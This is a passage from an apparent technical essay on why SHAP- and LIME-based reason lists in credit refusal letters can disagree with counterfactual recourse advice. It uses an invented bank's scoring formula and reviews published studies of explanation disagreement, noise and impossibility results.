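With the average person as the reference, cutting utilisation now ranks above earning more, so the website would recommend paying down the cards. This agrees with the letter, which gives utilisation as one of its two reasons, but the applicant has to make a change 20 percent larger, measured in standard deviations.

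An unweighted search finds the smallest change, so a weighted search can only match it or recommend a larger one. The possible increase grows as the weights become more unequal. Because utilisation has 2.5 times the importance of income, the weighted search could recommend a change in utilisation up to 2.5 times as large as the alternative change in income.

The last column of the table is more troubling. When the bank compares the applicant with people who barely pass and have short credit histories, the weighted search again recommends a raise. The choice of comparison group therefore affects the advice as well as the letter, whereas under the ordinary method it affects only the letter. A debatable decision about reference data can determine whether the applicant is told to pay off debts or look for a better job.

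Dividing by importance also prevents the search from recommending a change to any feature with an average value. If the applicant earned exactly the average of $4,000 a month, income would have an importance score of zero, and any change to it would have an infinite weighted distance. The search would never suggest a raise, even though $1,800 more a month would secure the loan.

Some importance scores leave the advice unchanged. LIME can return the formula's own weights, which are 15 points per standard deviation for income and 12.5 for utilisation. Dividing each required change by its weight keeps income ahead, at 0.09 against 0.13 for utilisation. A factor with a large weight already needs a smaller change, so the division counts the same advantage twice.

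Mc Grath and colleagues tried two sets of weights on 5,000 loan applications from the FICO home-equity data. One set used a statistical measure of how well each factor separates good from bad outcomes across the whole dataset. The other gave more weight to the factors in which the applicant differed from similar people with the wanted outcome. The table gives the average number of factors that a counterfactual changed.

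| Model | No weights | Importance across the dataset | Similar successful people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4.86 | 3.95 | 4.71 |
| Linear support vector machine | 2.50 | 2.01 | 2.44 |
| Neural network | 8.88 | 8.34 | 8.45 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.50 |

Importance weights shortened the counterfactuals by 11.2 percent on average. Nearly all of the gain came from the two linear models, where the number of changes fell by about a fifth. The tree model showed little improvement. In *Sparse Counterfactual Explanation for Financial Predictions*, Reddy, Chen and Hajimirsadeghi use a similar weighting on a credit-risk task and also report better counterfactuals.

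Advice can be shorter without matching the refusal letter, because the letter lists what counted against one person, while a ranking for the whole dataset is the same for every applicant. If credit history were the strongest factor overall, advice based on the ranking would steer even someone with a 20-year credit history towards it, though the bank could hardly cite it as a reason for refusing them.

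### Pruning a finished recommendation

*Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, Bian and Cao, 2024) warns against choosing what to change from importance scores computed separately from the counterfactual. The highest-ranked factors may not be the ones that lead to the counterfactual, so changing them can be counterproductive. The paper's method, COLA, takes a counterfactual produced by any search method and uses it as the reference for computing Shapley values. It then randomly selects a limited number of factors, with probability proportional to their scores, and changes only those.

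Suppose the website first suggests earning $2,000 more and cutting utilisation from 50 to 48 percent. Measured against that counterfactual, income scores −20 and utilisation −1. If COLA may keep only one change, it will keep the raise 20 times out of 21, and the raise alone brings the applicant to exactly 45. In tests on four datasets with twelve models and five search methods, You and colleagues reached the same results with 26 to 45 percent of the original changes.

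Pruning makes the scores fit the advice, whereas a weighted search does the reverse. The bank's letter would agree with the website only if the bank also used these scores for the letter. The letter would then omit credit history and have the drawbacks of any list based on counterfactuals.

### Choosing factors that move together

*Introducing User Feedback-Based Counterfactual Explanations (UFCE)* (Suffian, Alonso-Moral and Bogliolo, 2024) presents a search method that uses *mutual information*, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The algorithm measures the information that two factors share with each other, not with the decision. This makes the suggested combinations more realistic but does nothing in particular to match them to a reason list, although Suffian and colleagues say that the method concentrates on factors with a high impact on the outcome.

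A user first states which factors can change and how far. UFCE then looks for a record z that minimises

(distance in yes/no factors) + λ × (distance in numerical factors)

subject to two conditions: the model must give the wanted decision, and z must resemble real cases. One version changes a single factor. The others take pairs or triples that share a lot of information, move one factor and predict the rest from it. If people in the bank's records typically use 5 percentage points less of their limit for every extra $1,000 they earn, UFCE could recommend earning $1,600 more with utilisation at 42 percent. That closes the 20-point gap, with 16 points from income and 4 from utilisation. The advice now overlaps with the letter, though only by accident, and nothing ensures that this applicant's utilisation will fall when their pay rises.

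Suffian and colleagues tested the method on 50 bank-loan cases at five levels of leeway, from 20 to 100 percent of each factor's median absolute deviation. They counted a recommendation as feasible if it reversed the decision, stayed within the limits and looked like a real case. Averaged over the five levels, the results were:

| Method | Feasible recommendations |
|---|---|
| UFCE, one factor | 26% |
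| UFCE, two factors | 60% |
| UFCE, three factors | 82% |
| DiCE with the same limits | 43% |
| DiCE without them | 13% |
| Method of Ustun and colleagues | 12% |

DiCE with the same limits is the fairest comparison, since the last two methods searched without the numerical ranges and Suffian and colleagues applied those ranges only afterwards. On four further datasets, some version of UFCE again led on feasibility, once by only 18 cases to 17. The researchers simulated user feedback, so no users took part. The difference between the three versions of UFCE is the useful result for a bank that wants its advice to match its letter. Advice that could change only one factor left about three quarters of people without a feasible recommendation, and a rule that limits advice to the reasons in a letter restricts the search in a similar way.

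### Leaving out irrelevant factors

A milder rule would keep unimportant factors out of the advice and otherwise let the search run as usual. Ito and colleagues measure distance in this way, ignoring factors that are irrelevant to the decision and holding them at their present values. They were responding to the finding by Tominaga and colleagues that plain distance predicts poorly whether people accept a recommendation. They tried three ways of identifying irrelevant factors:

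- a weak correlation with the decision
- low importance in a model that predicts the decision
- the person's own statement that a factor has nothing to do with it

People's own statements worked best, ahead of the importance scores, which come closest to a lender's ranking. This gives only limited support to matching advice with a reason list. People's own views of relevance may have little to do with the letter. The loan applicant surely thinks income matters to a bank, so the search would still include income and the website would still recommend a raise. People's views can also be wrong, and an applicant who thinks card use is none of the bank's business would never find out that paying down the cards would get them the loan.

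If the bank used its own importance scores, the outcome would depend on the cut-off it chose. Income accounts for 2 points, or 4.7 percent, of the 43-point gap between the applicant and the average person. A 5 percent cut-off would exclude income and leave utilisation as the only possible advice, while a 4 percent cut-off would not change the recommendation.

### When the important factors cannot change

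If advice must come only from the listed reasons, a person can be left with no advice that works. With a pass mark of 55, the applicant would still be 5 points short after paying off the cards completely, and the applicant can't change their history. Earning $3,000 more would be enough to pass, but the letter doesn't list income as a reason.

A weighted search works better because it penalizes changes to unlisted factors without forbidding them. With the average person as the reference, it would recommend paying off the cards and earning $500 more. The total change is 2.33 standard deviations, about 17 percent more than the 2 needed for the raise alone, but the applicant gets usable advice that includes one of the stated reasons.

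Weights don't help if none of the important factors can be changed. The search then has to choose among factors that the letter doesn't mention, so the mismatch remains. This problem isn't rare, since Mothilal and colleagues found that changing only the top-ranked factors often fails to reverse a decision.

### One set of terms for both explanations

Instead of adjusting the advice, a bank could use a model simple enough to supply both explanations directly. In an additive model, each factor contributes its own number of points and the model adds them up. A traditional scorecard works like this, and so does the bank's formula:

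| Factor | Applicant's points | Average person's points | Points after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 38 | 40 | 58 at $5,800 |
| Credit history | 12 | 48 | 32 at 8 years |
| Utilisation | −25 | −20 | −5 at 10% |

Reasons come from subtracting the second column from the first, and recommendations come from comparing the first with the third. An applicant could check both by hand. Neither calculation involves sampling error or a separate approximation of the model, which removes two common causes of disagreement.

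Generalised additive models allow each factor's points to follow a curve instead of a straight line. GAM Coach, the interactive tool for exploring recommendations, divides each curve into steps and calculates how many points a move to another step would gain and how much effort it would take. A solver then finds the combination of moves that closes the shortfall with the least effort. The same curves could also be used to produce the reasons for the decision.

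Explanations derived from the same source can still disagree. The invented bank already uses an additive model, but its explanations don't match because the reference, the difficulty assigned to each change and the limits on change are separate choices.

The two explanations could be made to match without changing the model by using a different reference, such as the best value of every factor, a common choice that Nair and colleagues question. If the best values are $8,000 a month, 30 years of history and no card debt, the applicant loses 108 points on history, 42 on income and 25 on utilisation. The letter would then give history and income as the reasons, and the website already recommends a higher income. However, matching the advice does not make such an extreme reference more reasonable.

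Nonlinear scoring can cause another kind of mismatch. Suppose the bank took 25 points from anyone using more than 30 percent of their limit and 5 points from everyone else. The applicant, at 50 percent, would lose the same 25 points as an average person at 40 percent, so utilisation would have an importance score of zero and the letter would cite history and income. Yet cutting utilisation to 30 percent would now be the easiest way to pass, because it would gain 20 points for a change of only 0.8 standard deviations. The website would therefore recommend changing only utilisation, which the letter would not mention.

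For models without readable terms, a bank could derive both explanations from the same set of changes. *Interpretable Model-Aware Counterfactual Explanations for Random Forest* (2025) finds a comparable case with a different prediction and traces a path to it through the boundaries between the forest's decisions. The changes along the path form the explanation. *Viewing the process of generating counterfactuals as a source of knowledge* (2023) stores the effects of changes in a table and derives several kinds of explanation from it, including counterfactuals that stay within a user's limits. These explanations agree because they describe the same changes, but they don't show the applicant how their record compares with other people's.

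### Reasons that guarantee the decision

Logic provides a stronger connection. Researchers in this field treat a model as a set of conditions and prove statements about it. One of them is Marques-Silva, who with Huang called Shapley values fundamentally flawed. Instead of importance scores, they use sufficient reasons, which are sets of factors whose values guarantee the decision whatever the other factors are. A *minimal reason* is a sufficient reason that would no longer be sufficient if any factor were removed. A *minimal change* is a set of factors that can be changed to reverse the decision, when changing only some of them could not reverse it.

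Every valid change must alter at least one factor in every sufficient reason, because a reason left intact would still guarantee the refusal.

Conversely, if a set of factors includes at least one from every sufficient reason, some change to the factors in that set will bring approval. The factors outside the set can't contain a complete sufficient reason, so keeping them fixed doesn't guarantee refusal.

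A *hitting set* for a collection of sets shares at least one member with every set in the collection. The minimal changes are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal reasons, and vice versa. Anyone with a complete list of one can therefore work out the other without querying the model again.

Suppose a second bank refuses anyone with a short credit history, and also anyone who combines high utilisation with a low income. By its standards, the loan applicant has all three problems. There are two minimal reasons for the refusal:

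- {history}
- {utilisation, income}

A successful change has to deal with both. That leaves two minimal changes, {history, utilisation} and {history, income}. Each shares a factor with each reason:

| | Change history and utilisation | Change history and income |
|---|---|---|
| Reason: history | history | history |
| Reason: utilisation and income | utilisation | income |

The same argument settles when advice is possible at all. A person has no route to approval exactly when some sufficient reason consists entirely of factors they can't change. At the second bank, a short history is such a reason, so the applicant can only wait or apply elsewhere. (If a factor can change only within limits, the analyst has to define sufficiency over the values that the person can reach.)

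### A test for reason lists

Auditors can use this connection to test a reason list. If the list shares no factor with a valid recommendation, it is not a sufficient reason.

The first bank's letter lists history and utilisation, but its website recommends changing only income, so the letter can't be a complete account of the refusal. An income of $5,800 brings approval even if history stays at three years and utilisation at 50 percent. The only sufficient reason at this bank contains all three factors.

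A letter that fails the test can still be correct. American lenders have to give the *principal* reasons for a refusal, but those reasons don't have to guarantee the result. The test would matter if the bank told the applicant that history and utilisation were enough to explain the refusal, because its own website would disprove that claim.

Passing the test proves little. If the website recommended cutting utilisation, the recommendation would share a factor with the letter, but the letter would still be incomplete. To prove that a list is sufficient, an auditor would have to check it against every minimal change. Two explanations that share a factor may also disagree on direction or on which factor matters most.

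The result also depends on the range of values the auditor considers possible. "Whatever the income is" includes incomes the applicant will never have. If the auditor assumed that the applicant's income could not exceed $5,700, history and utilisation *would* be a sufficient reason, because the best possible score would be 44. The raise to $5,800 would no longer count as a possible change, so the connection between reasons and changes would hold. But someone would have to choose the $5,700 limit, much as someone has to choose the reference data for SHAP.

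Even when the two explanations share factors, they can't be the same statement. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* sets out nine properties that an explanation method might have and proves that several combinations are impossible. For example, a method that always returns an answer can't both use only values already in the person's record and guarantee that putting its answer into the record will change the decision, because putting present values into the record leaves it unchanged. "Your income is $3,800" and "an income of $5,800 would be approved" both concern income, but an applicant needs the first to know what counted against them and the second to know what to aim for. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, a general framework for describing explanation methods, likewise argues that a shared account must preserve the differences between them.

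### Computing guaranteed changes

An ordinary counterfactual describes a single altered record. If anything else about the person changes in the meantime, the promise may fail. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, strengthen it by combining the two kinds of logical explanation:

1. They find a minimal change and a record that makes it.
2. They find a minimal reason for the *new* decision that includes every changed factor, and prove that one always exists.
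3. Any other factors in that reason must stay as they are. The remaining factors can take any value without affecting the new decision.

At the second bank, this could produce the statement that a long history and low utilisation bring approval whatever the applicant's income. At the first bank, an income of $5,800 a month gives exactly 45 points, so the recommendation would have to include keeping both history and utilisation where they are. At $8,300 a month, the applicant would pass with three years of history even if they used their whole card limit, but that guarantee would require a raise of $4,500 instead of $2,000.

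This procedure makes the advice agree with the reasons for the future approval. The hitting-set result implies that the advice also includes at least one factor from every sufficient reason for the current refusal.

Ignatiev and colleagues ran it on 3,755 predictions from 21 public datasets with 7 to 60 factors each. The models they explained were small neural networks and collections of decision trees.

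| | Decision trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Factors in a minimal reason, average (median) | 9.0 (8) | 19.7 (15) |
| Factors in a minimal change, average (median) | 2.0 (1) | 2.1 (1) |
| Other factors that must stay as they are, average | 8.2 | 20.6 |
| Average time for a guaranteed change | 2.1 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

The method finished in every case. Its changes were usually no larger than those of ordinary searches. It altered no more factors than DiCE in 87 percent of cases for the trees and 80 percent for the networks.

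They also tested computing the two parts separately, by taking DiCE's counterfactuals and then calculating a minimal reason for each new decision. For the trees, 22.6 percent of these reasons left out at least one factor that DiCE had changed, compared with 9.2 percent for the networks. An omitted factor suggests wasted effort, because the reason guarantees the new decision even if that factor keeps its old value. Computing the parts together prevents this, which is the clearest measured benefit of building explanations to agree.

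However, the definition of a minimal change does not include effort. At the first bank, {income}, {history} and {utilisation} are all minimal changes, and the definition does not rank the one the applicant could manage above the others. A bank would still have to add limits and measures of effort, and those assumptions can be as debatable here as in any other search.

### The cost of computing and the length of reasons

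Finding one reason or one change is much easier than finding them all. Ignatiev and colleagues also tried to list every altered record that reversed a decision of the tree models with the fewest possible changes. Of the 3,755 attempts, 428 hit the five-minute limit. Those that finished found a median of 19 records and a maximum of 17,697. An auditor who checks a reason list against every minimal change to prove it sufficient may face a similarly long task. Using a solver to check directly whether the list guarantees the decision would be quicker, but it requires access to the model.

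The speeds also come from small models, with neural networks of at most 1,121 adjustable parameters and trees no more than four levels deep. The number of calls to the solver grows in proportion to the number of factors, but the time for each call depends on the model. A lender with a much larger model can't assume it would get an answer in two seconds.

Length is a greater obstacle to using such reasons in a letter. According to the CFPB commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help, but the average minimal reason had 9 factors for the trees and nearly 20 for the networks. They are this long because, by the hitting-set result, any factor that can reverse the decision on its own has to appear in *every* sufficient reason. If a dozen factors can each do so, every sufficient reason has at least a dozen entries, whichever algorithm is used to find it.

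Long reasons also make agreement less informative, because a list of most of a model's factors will overlap with almost any advice. A sufficient letter from the first bank would agree with whatever the website recommended, but the applicant would learn only that the bank had used all three factors.

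## How often the two disagree, and how much of it is noise

If the bank's letter and website disagree because they answer different questions, clear labels would solve the problem, but labels won't help if the calculations are so unreliable that the same model might produce different reasons for the same applicant tomorrow. The dispute therefore depends on how common mismatches are and how many come from *noise*, meaning random choices in the calculation, such as which people the computer draws as reference data.

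### Do the top-ranked factors reverse the decision?

Mothilal and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison in 2021. They trained models on German Credit (20 factors), LendingClub loans (8 factors) and Adult-Income, a census dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000 (8 factors). For 200 people from each dataset, they ranked the factors with LIME and SHAP, then searched for counterfactuals with DiCE and with Wachter and colleagues' original method. In one test, the search could change only one factor, ranked first, second or third, and in another it could change only the factors outside the top three. They requested between one and eight different counterfactuals per person and recorded the share found.

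On German Credit, changing one top-ranked factor reversed the decision in under half of attempts, and often in under 30 percent, while changing the seventeen factors outside the top three reversed it almost every time. Seventeen factors would probably reverse more decisions than one even if the ranking were perfect, so this gap doesn't show that the importance scores are wrong. Comparisons within the top three are fairer. There, a higher-ranked factor generally reversed more decisions than a lower-ranked one, so the rankings did contain information about what would change the decision. The only exception was LIME's second factor on Adult-Income, usually education.

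LendingClub was different because one factor dominated. The company gives each loan one of seven grades, based partly on the borrower's credit score. LIME ranked the grade first for 98 percent of people and SHAP for 73 percent. When the researchers requested one counterfactual, changing LIME's top factor nearly always produced it. The success rate fell as they requested more, and when they requested more than four, changing factors outside the top three worked better. But each borrower has only six other grades to move to, so changing the grade alone could never produce eight different counterfactuals. A refused borrower needs only one way to get the loan, so the result for a single counterfactual is more relevant.

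Mothilal and colleagues also held each top factor fixed and let the search change everything else. On Adult-Income and German Credit, the search still found a counterfactual almost every time. A mismatch between explanation and recourse was therefore possible for nearly everyone.

### Correlations and the hospital case

The researchers then compared average importance scores with how often each counterfactual method changed a factor. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. On German Credit, DiCE's frequencies had a correlation below 0.25 with both LIME and SHAP, and the correlation sometimes turned negative as the number of counterfactuals grew. On LendingClub, all the methods correlated well because they all picked out the loan grade. These correlations use averages over 200 people, so they don't measure how often one person's two explanations matched.

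On German Credit, DiCE most often changed the number of loans a person already had at the bank and the number of dependants, which LIME ranked 13th and 18th. These two factors came first and second in DiCE's ranking for 98 percent of the people tested. A ranking that varies so little from person to person probably reflects the search method more than their applications. Mothilal and colleagues also describe no limits on what people could change, so their results concern counterfactuals in general, not recourse recommendations.

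A more realistic test used a neural network that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital from 222 factors: 200 possible complaints, 13 measures from the initial assessment and 9 demographic details. LIME gave most importance to the complaints, SHAP to the demographic details and DiCE to the initial assessment. LIME and SHAP, both feature-importance methods, were almost uncorrelated. The closest pair was LIME and DiCE, which is a counterfactual method. LIME's third-ranked factor yielded nearly twice as many counterfactuals as its first or second. In about a quarter of cases, that third factor was the severity level assigned by the triage nurse.

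An auditor who used only LIME might conclude that demographic details hardly affected admissions, while one who used SHAP or DiCE would question whether admissions were fair. However, the researchers gave SHAP only one reference case, made of median values, and acknowledge that this may have limited it.

### SHAP and four counterfactual algorithms

Yuan, McAreavey and colleagues, in *Multi-Granular Evaluation of Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), compared SHAP with three versions of DiCE and with Alibi-CFRL, which learns to produce counterfactuals by trial and error. They restricted the counterfactuals in some ways, such as forbidding changes to race and sex. They conclude that counterfactuals do not change most of the factors SHAP ranks highest.

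The evidence for this is thin. The researchers examined two people from each of two datasets, one close to the average and one far from it, and read the SHAP rankings off charts without calculating a rate of agreement. Their conclusion holds for the person close to the average in the census data. SHAP ranked working hours and education highest for that person, but 14 of the 15 counterfactuals changed capital gains, while four changed hours and two changed education.

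The printed counterfactuals for the unusual person in the same dataset agree more closely with SHAP. SHAP again put working hours among the top factors, and 15 of the 20 counterfactuals changed them, more than any other factor. The person worked 70 hours a week. Fourteen counterfactuals lowered this, in one case to 24, and one raised it to 84. For the typical German Credit applicant, SHAP's main reason for refusal was credit history, which 8 of 19 counterfactuals changed. Four people are too few to establish a general rate, and these four don't all support the same conclusion.

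In the more recent *FLEX* experiment on loan applications, SHAP and DiCE agreed much more closely, with the same top three factors. The rate of mismatch evidently varies a lot with the data.

### Running SHAP twice

None of these comparisons can be interpreted without knowing how much a method's results vary when it is run again on the same decision. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the person fixed and ran SHAP five times, drawing 100 new reference cases each time. In their opening example, a model trained on the German Credit data refuses a loan with high confidence. The first run attributes the refusal to the loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. The second attributes it instead to savings, the checking account and credit history.

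Most cases were less extreme. With one type of neural network, the most important factor stayed first in 96 to 97 percent of runs on German Credit and a small diabetes dataset. On Give Me Some Credit, it stayed first in only 70 percent, and two runs on the same person disagreed about the most important factor 43 percent of the time. Drawing the reference cases more carefully reduced that disagreement to 32 percent.

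The scores themselves barely moved, but rankings are unstable when several factors have nearly equal scores, because a tiny change can reorder them. If the invented bank estimates its averages from 100 randomly drawn people, the applicant's score for history typically varies by about 2.4 points from one draw to the next, the score for income by 1.5 and the score for utilisation by 1.25. History, at −36, always stays first. But utilisation and income are only 3 points apart, so in about 6 percent of draws income overtakes utilisation and becomes the second reason, and the letter matches the website by chance. With 1,000 people in each draw, income would almost never overtake utilisation.

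A bank could avoid the variation by using K-means to replace the reference cases with a few representative averages. Repeated runs then agree closely, but their results differ from those based on the full training data. Hwang and colleagues compared the top-three lists from the two approaches. For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, 89 percent of the K-means lists differed from the full-data lists by more than the researchers' threshold, compared with 6 percent of the lists from random draws. They point out that compressing the reference data changes what SHAP calculates, so the difference isn't simply an error.

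### Importance methods compared with each other

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen importance methods disagree about the same prediction. From the interviews they derived six measures of agreement:

- *Feature agreement* is the share of the top factors that two lists have in common.
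- *Rank agreement* counts only shared factors in the same position.
- *Sign agreement* counts only shared factors that push the result in the same direction.
- *Signed rank agreement* requires the same position and the same direction.
- *Rank correlation* compares how two methods order a chosen set of factors.
- *Pairwise rank agreement* is the share of all pairs of factors that both methods put in the same order.

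They applied these measures to six methods, including LIME and SHAP. Feature agreement was relatively high on COMPAS, a dataset with seven factors about criminal defendants. But the researchers compared the top five factors, and any two lists of five out of seven must share at least three. Rank correlation was more revealing, and showed that for a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ordered the factors in partly opposite ways for a number of defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has more factors.

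Little of this disagreement was sampling noise, because the researchers ran each method until more samples made no real difference, or used far more samples than usual. The pattern suggests that the disagreement came from what the methods measure. Two of them measure *sensitivity*, how strongly the output responds to a small change in a factor. Two others multiply sensitivity by the factor's value or its distance from a reference. The methods within each pair agreed with each other but disagreed with the other pair. In the bank's formula, income's sensitivity is its weight of 1, while its score after multiplying is −2.

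Practitioners don't have a good way to handle this disagreement. When Krishna and colleagues showed some of them pairs of conflicting explanations, 86 percent of the responses relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted to not knowing how to choose.

### Counterfactual methods compared with each other

*Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (Brughmans, Melis and Martens, 2023) tested ten counterfactual algorithms on 40 datasets, explaining 200 cases per dataset for both a random forest and a neural network. In one example, a model predicted that a 26-year-old widow earns less than $50,000. Nine algorithms found a counterfactual. Two changed only her capital gains, while four changed her race.

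Someone with all ten algorithms could leave almost any factor out of an explanation. On average, 99.6 percent of a dataset's factors were missing from at least one algorithm's counterfactual. Including a particular factor was harder, because only about 62 percent of factors appeared in at least one counterfactual. A bank could therefore often choose an explanation that suits it, as Bove and colleagues warned.

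The amount of disagreement depended heavily on the dataset and on what the algorithm was designed to find, but little on the type of model. Six of the algorithms are designed to find records that resemble real people, which usually means changing many factors. One of these changed about 74 percent of factors on average. The other four are designed only to find records close to the original, and the one that changed the fewest factors changed about 15 percent. All ten produce changes that reverse the decision, so their disagreement doesn't mean that any of them is wrong.

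### Retrained and equally accurate models

The model also depends partly on chance. A neural network starts training from random settings, so two networks trained on the same data can be equally accurate and still work differently. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, measured how much this affects SHAP-style explanations. For each of three datasets, they trained the best model 100 times, changing only the random starting point and the order of the training data. They also took the top 3 percent of 1,224 models of several types. They used the same reference cases throughout, so the differences came from the models, not the sampling.

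The table gives the average chance that two models from the same group would produce different explanations for the same person. Two explanations count as different if they contain different factors or if a factor affects the decision in a different direction.

| | UCI Credit Card | Give Me Some Credit | Car insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top three differ, retrained copies | 51% | 36% | 43% |
| Top three differ, best models of several types | 79% | 60% | 77% |
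| A top-three factor reverses direction, retrained copies | 2% | 2% | 0.2% |
| A top-three factor reverses direction, best models of several types | 37% | 11% | 13% |

The decisions were much more stable than the reasons given for them. With a pass mark that accepted half of all applicants, two models disagreed about whether to accept someone in only 4 to 13 percent of cases.

Recommendations also depend on the model. In *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) generated recommendations for one model and tested them on others of similar accuracy. Recommendations that made the smallest possible change generally worked less well on the other models than those that moved people towards records typical of successful applicants. The second kind requires larger changes, which for one 36-year-old with a record of late payments amounted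 to paying everything on time.

The invented applicant's recommendation is fragile because $5,800 a month gives exactly 45 points. If retraining reduced the weight on income by 2 percent, the applicant would still fall about one point short after earning the extra $2,000.

None of this explains why a letter and a website disagree about the *same* model. Retraining contributes to a mismatch only if the bank explains the old model in the letter and the new one on the website. That could easily happen if the website updates automatically and the applicant looks at it months after the refusal.

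### The two kinds of disagreement side by side

Brughmans and colleagues measured disagreement within and between the two types of explanation on the same scale. They calculated the share of one explanation's factors that were missing from the other and used the top seven factors as SHAP's explanation. These are the averages over all the relevant pairs of methods:

| Share of a counterfactual's factors missing from | Random forest | Neural network |
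|---|---|---|
| Another algorithm's counterfactual | 43% | 45% |
| SHAP's top seven | 71% | 81% |

As measured, counterfactuals disagree with SHAP considerably more than with each other, which supports the view that the two types of explanation are answers to different questions. But the gap is probably too wide, because four of the ten algorithms are versions of a single method, which makes counterfactuals look more alike than they are.

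The SHAP lists also seem to have been shorter than intended. Three of the datasets have only six factors, so a list of the top seven should include all of them. But for the random forest on one of these datasets, SHAP and all the other methods together covered only 60 percent of the factors on average. Shorter lists leave out more of the factors that the counterfactuals change, which inflates the figures in the bottom row.

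Mothilal and colleagues' correlations give less support to a clear division between importance scores and counterfactuals, because methods of the same type did not always agree best. On German Credit, Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual method correlated less with DiCE, the other counterfactual method, than with LIME and SHAP. In the hospital case, LIME correlated more with DiCE than with SHAP, the other importance method.

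These studies also mix noise with disagreement that comes from the methods' different purposes, and a bank would want to separate the two. When Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP, the differences were noise, and a bank could reduce them by using more reference cases. Much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues and Brughmans and colleagues measured comes from the methods' different purposes, and no amount of extra computation would remove it. So a high rate of disagreement among feature-importance methods, or among recourse methods, doesn't prove that mismatches between the two types are noise.

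### An experiment that would separate them

A lender could settle the matter for its own model with a fairly simple experiment:

1. Fix the model, the reference data, the measure of effort and the limits on what people can change.
2. Produce a reason list and a recommendation for each refused applicant as usual, and record how often they share no factor.
3. Remove the noise by averaging each applicant's importance scores over many runs and using a search that is certain to find the easiest change.
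4. Record the rate of mismatch again.

Any mismatch that disappears between steps 2 and 4 was noise. To explain the remaining mismatches, the lender could alter one setting at a time, such as by dropping the limits on change or using a different comparison group. It should also work out how often the two would match by chance. If the letter lists 4 of 20 factors and the recommendation changes one, a factor chosen at random would be in the letter a fifth of the time.

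Parts of this experiment have already been done. Brunet and colleagues held the reference cases fixed, and Hwang and colleagues measured the variation between runs. Cheon and colleagues fixed the limits on change and found that many SHAP lists contained no responsive factor, but they checked the lists against every possible single change rather than against one recommendation.

The invented bank allows a small version of the experiment without noise, because its formula gives exact scores and an exact easiest change. Suppose again that the three factors vary independently and follow bell curves, and that the bank applies the same rules to every applicant. Nobody can change their credit history, and income gives more points per standard deviation than utilisation, so the website tells everyone to earn more. The letter lists the two factors with the lowest scores. For about 38 percent of refused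 applicants, those two factors don't include income.

All of that mismatch comes from the two explanations answering different questions. If the bank drew 100 reference cases at random for each letter, some applicants would get a mismatch that exact scores would have avoided. Others would get a match that exact scores would not have given, as happens to the applicant in 6 percent of draws. Because noise can cause either error, a lender can't assume that its observed mismatch rate is too high.

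## Whether one explanation can serve both purposes

Even if a lender removed all the noise from its calculations, it would still find mismatches, so it might try to replace the letter and the website with a single set of scores. Each score would show how much a factor mattered and which way to change it, so the reasons could never conflict with the advice. Such scores can exist for a formula as simple as the invented bank's, but researchers have proved that they can't exist for some more complicated models.

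### Advice that works and scores that don't jump

A single explanation must at least give recourse advice that works and assign nearly identical feature-importance scores to nearly identical applicants. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some models, no method can do both.

They treat an explanation as a direction. For a person with record x, the explanation φ(x) contains one number per factor. A positive number means that the factor should go up, a negative number means that it should go down, and the relative sizes give the proportions. A counterfactual also fits this description, because subtracting the person's record from the altered one leaves a direction. The two demands then become:

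- *Recourse sensitivity*: if a person can get the wanted result by moving no further than a distance δ, then some move within that distance in the direction φ(x) gets it.
- *Robustness*: φ(x) is a continuous function of x, so the scores never jump.

Both definitions are lenient. The direction doesn't have to be the easiest one, and if nothing the person can do would work, the scores can be anything. Continuous scores can still change steeply. This makes the theorem stronger, because a method that can't meet these definitions can't meet stricter versions of them either.

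Robustness is a sensible minimum for a lender's reasons, because it would be hard to defend citing income for one refusal and card debt for an almost identical one. But it is far from sufficient, because the reasons also have to be accurate.

### A proof with one factor

Fokkema and colleagues use the example of a model that rejects profile pictures in which the person doesn't stand out from the background. Let x be the person's brightness minus the background's, measured in units of the required contrast. The model's score is x², and it accepts pictures that score at least 1, so the person must be much darker (x ≤ −1) or much lighter (x ≥ 1) than the background. Suppose users can change x by at most 1.5.

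| x | Move down to reach −1 | Move up to reach 1 | What works |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | Down only |
| −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 | Either |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 | Either |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 | Up only |

φ(x) has to be negative between −1 and −0.5, where only a move down works, and positive between 0.5 and 1, where only a move up works. A continuous function must pass through zero to get from negative to positive, and here it must do so somewhere from −0.5 to 0.5. A score of zero gives no direction, so the explanation provides no recourse at that point, even though everyone in that range could get their picture accepted by moving either way.

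The conflict arises only when users can change x by at least 1 but less than 2, so that some can only move down, others can only move up, and a group in the middle can do either. If they could change x by less than 1, those in the middle couldn't reach either side, and the score could pass through zero there without failing anyone. If they could change it by 2 or more, everyone could move up, and the score could be positive throughout.

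The full theorem extends this to any number of factors and to other goals, such as raising a credit score by a set amount. It assumes that the goal depends only on the model's outputs, that a person who lacks the wanted result can still be able to get it, and that people's records can vary along some line longer than δ. Under those conditions, there is always a continuous model for which no method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

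In the picture example, φ(x) = 2x gives workable advice to every refused user except those at exactly zero. That one failure matters because continuity also keeps the scores small near zero. In a model with many factors, a letter that lists only the highest scores would tend to omit this factor for the people who could succeed by changing it in either direction.

### How LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals fail

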